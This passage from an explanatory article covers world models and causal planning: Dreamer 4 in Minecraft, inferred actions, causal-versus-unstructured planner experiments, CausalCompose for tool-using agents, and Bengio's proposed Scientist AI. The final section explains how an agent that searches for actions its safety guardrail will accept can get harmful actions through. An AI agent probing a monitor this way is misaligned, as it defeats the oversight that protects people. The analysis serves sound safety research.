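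The hardest goal was to find a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 found one in only 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long games, but no earlier agent had done so from recordings alone. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step towards a diamond, in 29% of games, compared with 11% for an imitation agent built on a large vision-language model. A fixed list of sub-tasks guided the agent towards the diamond, so here too people had supplied part of the plan.

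The diamond-finding agent learned from the full set of recordings, including all the actions. In a separate test, Hafner and colleagues kept all the video but removed most of the actions, then measured how well the world model predicted the on-screen effects of actions. They scored it on a scale from 0%, for a model trained without actions, to 100%, for one trained with all of them. With 100 hours of actions, it scored 85% on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. With 10 hours, it scored 53% and 75%.

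The model could also apply what it had learned about actions to unfamiliar places. Minecraft has two other worlds, which look very different from the main one. A model that saw them only in video without recorded actions still scored 76% and 80% there. This supports the view that passive video can supply most of a world model, with a small amount of action data to show what the controls do. But Hafner and colleagues did not test whether an agent trained in such a model would play as well.

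### Keeping the player's intentions out of the predictions

Dreamer 4's training guards against mistakes like those in the prize-or-frog problem by giving a description of the current task, such as mining iron, to the policy but not to the world model. A world model that received the description could learn that iron tends to appear when the task is to mine iron, and a policy that practised inside it would then find iron too easily. Hafner and colleagues describe withholding the task from the world model as crucial for avoiding causal confusion.

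They also oversampled recordings in which a player completed one of the tasks, because these are the most useful for learning what to do. They left out the extra samples when training the world model to make predictions, since training on too many successes would make the simulated game easier than the real one.

Hafner and colleagues asked a person to play inside several world models, including an earlier Minecraft model called Oasis, and attempt sixteen tasks, such as building a small wall. When the player placed a few blocks in the larger version of Oasis, the model soon filled in large structures that the player had not built. Hafner and colleagues attribute this to a poor understanding of the game's rules. Another likely reason is that Oasis predicts what players usually do next. People who place a few blocks usually go on to place more, so the blocks are evidence of a plan to build.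 The prediction is therefore reasonable for a recording but wrong for a player who has just stopped. The player completed five of the tasks in Oasis and fourteen in Dreamer 4.

Dreamer 4 could still have a hidden confounder, because its world model's context covers only 9.6 seconds and human players remember much more. A player who saw iron ore a minute ago may turn round and dig towards it. The model has no record of that sighting, so it could learn that digging in an ordinary-looking wall finds iron more often than it really does. Rezende and colleagues count anything the players used that the model lacks as a potential confounder. Dreamer 4 trains without the real game, so its training cannot correct such an error.

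### Actions inferred from video

Engineers can also try to work out the missing actions from the video. Zhu calls a network that does this an inverse dynamics model. It takes two successive states and predicts the action that came between them. OpenAI's Minecraft agent, VPT, learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube video that such a network had labeled with actions.

In Hafner and colleagues' tests, VPT rarely got further than making sticks. An imitator trained only on the paid players' real actions did better with about a hundredth as much data. Its design was also more modern, so we cannot tell how much of the difference came from errors in the inferred actions in VPT's training data.

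Inferring actions from video is difficult when other things in the scene also move. In Minecraft, the view moves backwards both when the player steps back and when a monster knocks the player back. If a network labels both as "step back", the planner will learn that stepping back tends to happen near monsters and to reduce health.

The problem is worse when a system has no real actions to learn from and must learn a code for whatever changes between frames. Suppose a robot's arm takes up 2% of the picture and a tree swaying behind it takes up 30%. If the code has only two values, recording which way the tree moved will predict the next frame better than recording which way the arm moved. A planner that uses this code will treat the tree's movement as something it can choose. A small sample of real actions would help by showing which changes the robot controls.

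Inferred actions can also hide failures. Suppose people push ten stuck doors and five open. If the other five don't move, the video may show little sign of a push, and the network may label those cases "no action". Every push in the labelled data would then open a door, although only half of the real pushes did. V-JEPA 2-AC's training data could contain a mild version of this error, because Assran and colleagues calculated each action from how far the arm had moved. If an operator pushed the arm against something solid, the data would record no movement rather than a failed attempt.

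### Testing causal structure in small systems

None of these planners has an explicit causal model. To find out whether one would help, Madapathi compared planners that differed only in their forward models. He expected causal structure to be most useful when there was little data relative to the size of the system, or when the planner considered actions unlike those in its training data, such as new combinations of familiar ones.

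The experiments used seven artificial environments, five with 10 variables and two with 20. Each variable's value depended on noise and on the values of some of the other variables one step earlier. The training data covered 10,000 steps, and at about half of them the experimenter set one randomly chosen variable to a random value. With this many interventions and no confounding, every model had a fair chance to learn the effects of actions.

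The causal model used a small network for each variable and learned which other variables affected it. Three unstructured models, including a transformer, each used a single network to predict the whole next state. In each test, the planner had six possible actions and had to avoid any that would push one variable past a safety limit within three steps. In a quarter of the tests, no action was safe and the planner was supposed to do nothing.

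Some environments were harder than others, so Madapathi measured excess violations:

excess = (v − v_perfect) / (v_none − v_perfect)

Here v is the planner's rate of unsafe choices, v_perfect is the rate for a planner that knows the true rules, and v_none is the rate for one that assumes its actions change nothing. In one environment, v was 7.6%, v_perfect was 3.7% and v_none was 37.7%, so the excess was about 0.11.

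| Forward model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best unstructured model, told what actions set | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Best unstructured model, as trained | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal model that had to learn its variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

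On the smaller systems with familiar actions, the gap between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise, and the causal model was safer in only 8 of 15 matched comparisons. As Madapathi had predicted, its advantage was clearer when an action set two variables at once, which never happened in training. In those cases it was safer in 13 of 15 comparisons.

The second and third rows show that much of the benefit did not require a causal graph. Madapathi applied a simple correction to the unstructured models, in which the planner predicted the next state as if nobody had acted, overwrote the variables that the action would set, and continued from there. This reduced the excess from 0.40 to 0.28 for unfamiliar pairs on the smaller systems. An engineer who knows which variables each action sets can do the same for any model.

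The remaining advantage seems to come partly from the graph and partly from giving each variable its own network. With 500 steps of training data, the causal model had not ruled out any links between variables, but its excess on unfamiliar pairs was still 0.29, compared with 0.48 for the best unstructured model without the correction.

The bottom row shows a problem that could also affect systems that learn from images or text. In this version, the model had to learn its own internal variables, and nothing ensured that its third variable, for example, matched the third real one. An action meant for one real variable could therefore change a mixture of several. Requiring a sparse graph, one with few arrows, made the problem worse. When Madapathi dropped that requirement on the smaller systems, the excess fell from 0.68 to 0.35.

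Even a causal model with the true graph had an excess of 0.24 on the smaller systems. Most of its mistakes came from noisy measurements and imprecise mechanisms. The environments also suited the causal model unusually well because they followed the kind of rules it assumed.

An earlier version of the study claimed a 36-fold reduction in safety violations, from 18% with a transformer to 0.5% with a causal model. Madapathi withdrew the claim after finding that the causal model had learned an empty graph in every run. The task required knowing only that setting a variable to a value gives it that value. The unsafe values were also larger than any in the training data, and the transformer could not extrapolate to them. When Madapathi moved them into the training range, the transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

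### Hidden causes and tool-using agents

Madapathi's training data had no hidden confounders. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) examined how hidden confounders affect agents that work with several connected services, such as a shop's payment and delivery systems.

They prove that a model fitted perfectly to confounded records makes an error that no amount of further observational data can remove. When the agent acts, the model's average squared error exceeds that of the correct interventional prediction by

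(interventional prediction − observational prediction)²

In the prize-or-frog problem, a prize counts as 1 and a frog as 0. The observational prediction is always 1, which is wrong half the time and has an average squared error of 0.5. The correct prediction of 1/2 has a squared error of 0.25 every time. The difference is 0.25, which equals (1/2 − 1)².

If the model is wrong about the payment system, the error also feeds into its prediction for the delivery system. The error may grow, shrink or cancel out as it spreads, depending on how strongly the services affect each other.

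In simulations, the observational model's error rose from 0.043 without confounding to 16.3 with strong confounding, while the error of a model with the true causal graph stayed near 0.04. Without confounding, the two models were almost equally accurate, as defenders of conditional prediction would expect. In another test, the causal model's advantage fell by about half as the observed variables became better predictors of the hidden one.

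Song and Cai built CausalCompose, a system for language-model agents. It records how each service responds to actions and uses this to work out which services affect others. Before the agent acts, the system checks whether the necessary earlier steps are complete and predicts the action's consequences. Afterwards, it compares the prediction with what happened. Song and Cai tested it on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and on household tasks in a text-based simulation.

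| Tasks completed | Shop | Airline | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 38% | 18% | 42% |
| Model of usual sequences | 33% | 33% | 37% |
| True causal graph | 52% | 24% | 43% |
| CausalCompose | 55% | 39% | 50% |

CausalCompose did best in all three settings, but it is unclear how much of its advantage came from causal knowledge. Agents that were just given the true causal graph did worse than CausalCompose in every setting, and worse on airline tasks than agents with a model of usual sequences. In a smaller test of agents with the true graph, highlighting the current goal raised their success rate from 45% to 75% without adding any causal information. The main comparison did not test a model of usual sequences with CausalCompose's checks before and after each action, so those checks may account for much of the gain.

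Many of the customer-service scores are exact multiples of 1/21, which suggests that those conditions used few tasks. Song and Cai advise against treating the results as precise rankings. Their method for finding links keeps a link after one confirmed response. They prove that enough trials will find every true link, but not that the method will exclude false ones.

### Learning the variables from pictures

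Madapathi found that causal structure did more harm than good when a model had to learn its own variables. Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues had more success in *Language Agents Meet Causality* (2024) with a method designed to find the real variables. It assumes that each one responds to the agent's actions in a distinct pattern, and uses those patterns to tell them apart. It then uses a small set of labelled pictures to connect the learned variables to words.

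The experiments used a small grid of cars and traffic lights and a simulated kitchen. The model learned from pictures and short descriptions of random actions, such as "you toggled the cyan traffic light". With a million pictures of the grid, the learned variables matched the real ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 out of 1, but with 15,000 pictures they scored only 0.60. A causal model can learn suitable variables from images, but it may need a lot of data even in a very simple world.

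The search is like the robot's, except that a language model suggests which actions to try. The causal model predicts the results of those actions, and the language model judges which results look promising. In the baseline, the same language model also predicted the results.

On grid problems of up to eight steps, the planner with the causal model succeeded 42% of the time and the baseline 6%. On kitchen problems of up to four steps, the figures were 44% and 11%. The gap partly reflects how quickly errors accumulate. When the researchers supplied a sequence of eight actions on the grid, the causal model predicted the final state correctly 76% of the time and the language model less than 1% of the time.

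However, the causal model had trained on the environment, while the language model had only a written description and two examples. An ordinary transition model trained on the same million pictures might also have beaten the language model. The experiment shows that general knowledge from text cannot replace learning how a particular environment works, but not that the learner needs causal structure.

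The causal model also did worse than the language model at one task, predicting what happens when the agent picks up an object. It was right 43% of the time, compared with 69% for the language model. Gkountouras and colleagues think this is because their model treats an object's three coordinates as independent, although they change together when someone lifts it. A wrong assumption about structure can thus make a model's predictions less accurate than those of a model with no explicit structure.

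### Turning a predictor into a planner

V-JEPA 2-AC was trained only to predict. Researchers turned it into a planner by adding a goal image and a short search procedure, with no reward or further training. The same should be possible with any system that accurately predicts what would happen if someone took a given action. Richens and Everitt proved a general result of this kind, that a correct causal model is enough to find the best policy.

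In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that AI agents with their own goals could become dangerous, and proposed building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. One part would produce theories that explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are.

A useful Scientist AI would have to answer interventional questions, since scientists want to know what a drug or a public policy would do. But anyone who could ask it thousands of such questions could also use it to plan, by listing possible actions, asking how likely each one was to achieve their goal, and choosing the best. They might not even need to search over actions. Zhu points out that an agent's policy is itself a prediction of the next action given the situation and the task. A system that can predict what a skilled person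 would do next can be made to act by carrying out its predictions.

Bengio and colleagues answer that the Scientist AI would have no lasting goals to drive actions or long-term plans, so it would not begin such a search itself. They also suggest using it as a guardrail for other AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and a fixed rule would block the action if that probability were too high.

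This addresses the risk that the predictor itself will pursue a goal. It does not stop someone else from combining the predictor with a goal and a search procedure, so its developers would also have to control who can query it and how they use the answers.

The difference between a guardrail and a planner can be small. Madapathi's planner first rejects actions that look unsafe, which on its own would be a guardrail. It becomes a planner by then choosing the best remaining action, using the same predictions.

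A guardrail also needs those predictions to be interventional. Suppose it learned from records of electricians who cut wires and were almost never hurt, because they had switched off the power first. If the records do not mention that the power was off, the guardrail will predict that cutting a wire is safe and let an agent cut a live one.

An agent that searches for an action its guardrail will accept can make it more likely that a harmful action gets through. If the guardrail wrongly passes 1% of harmful actions, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that proposes a hundred different harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.
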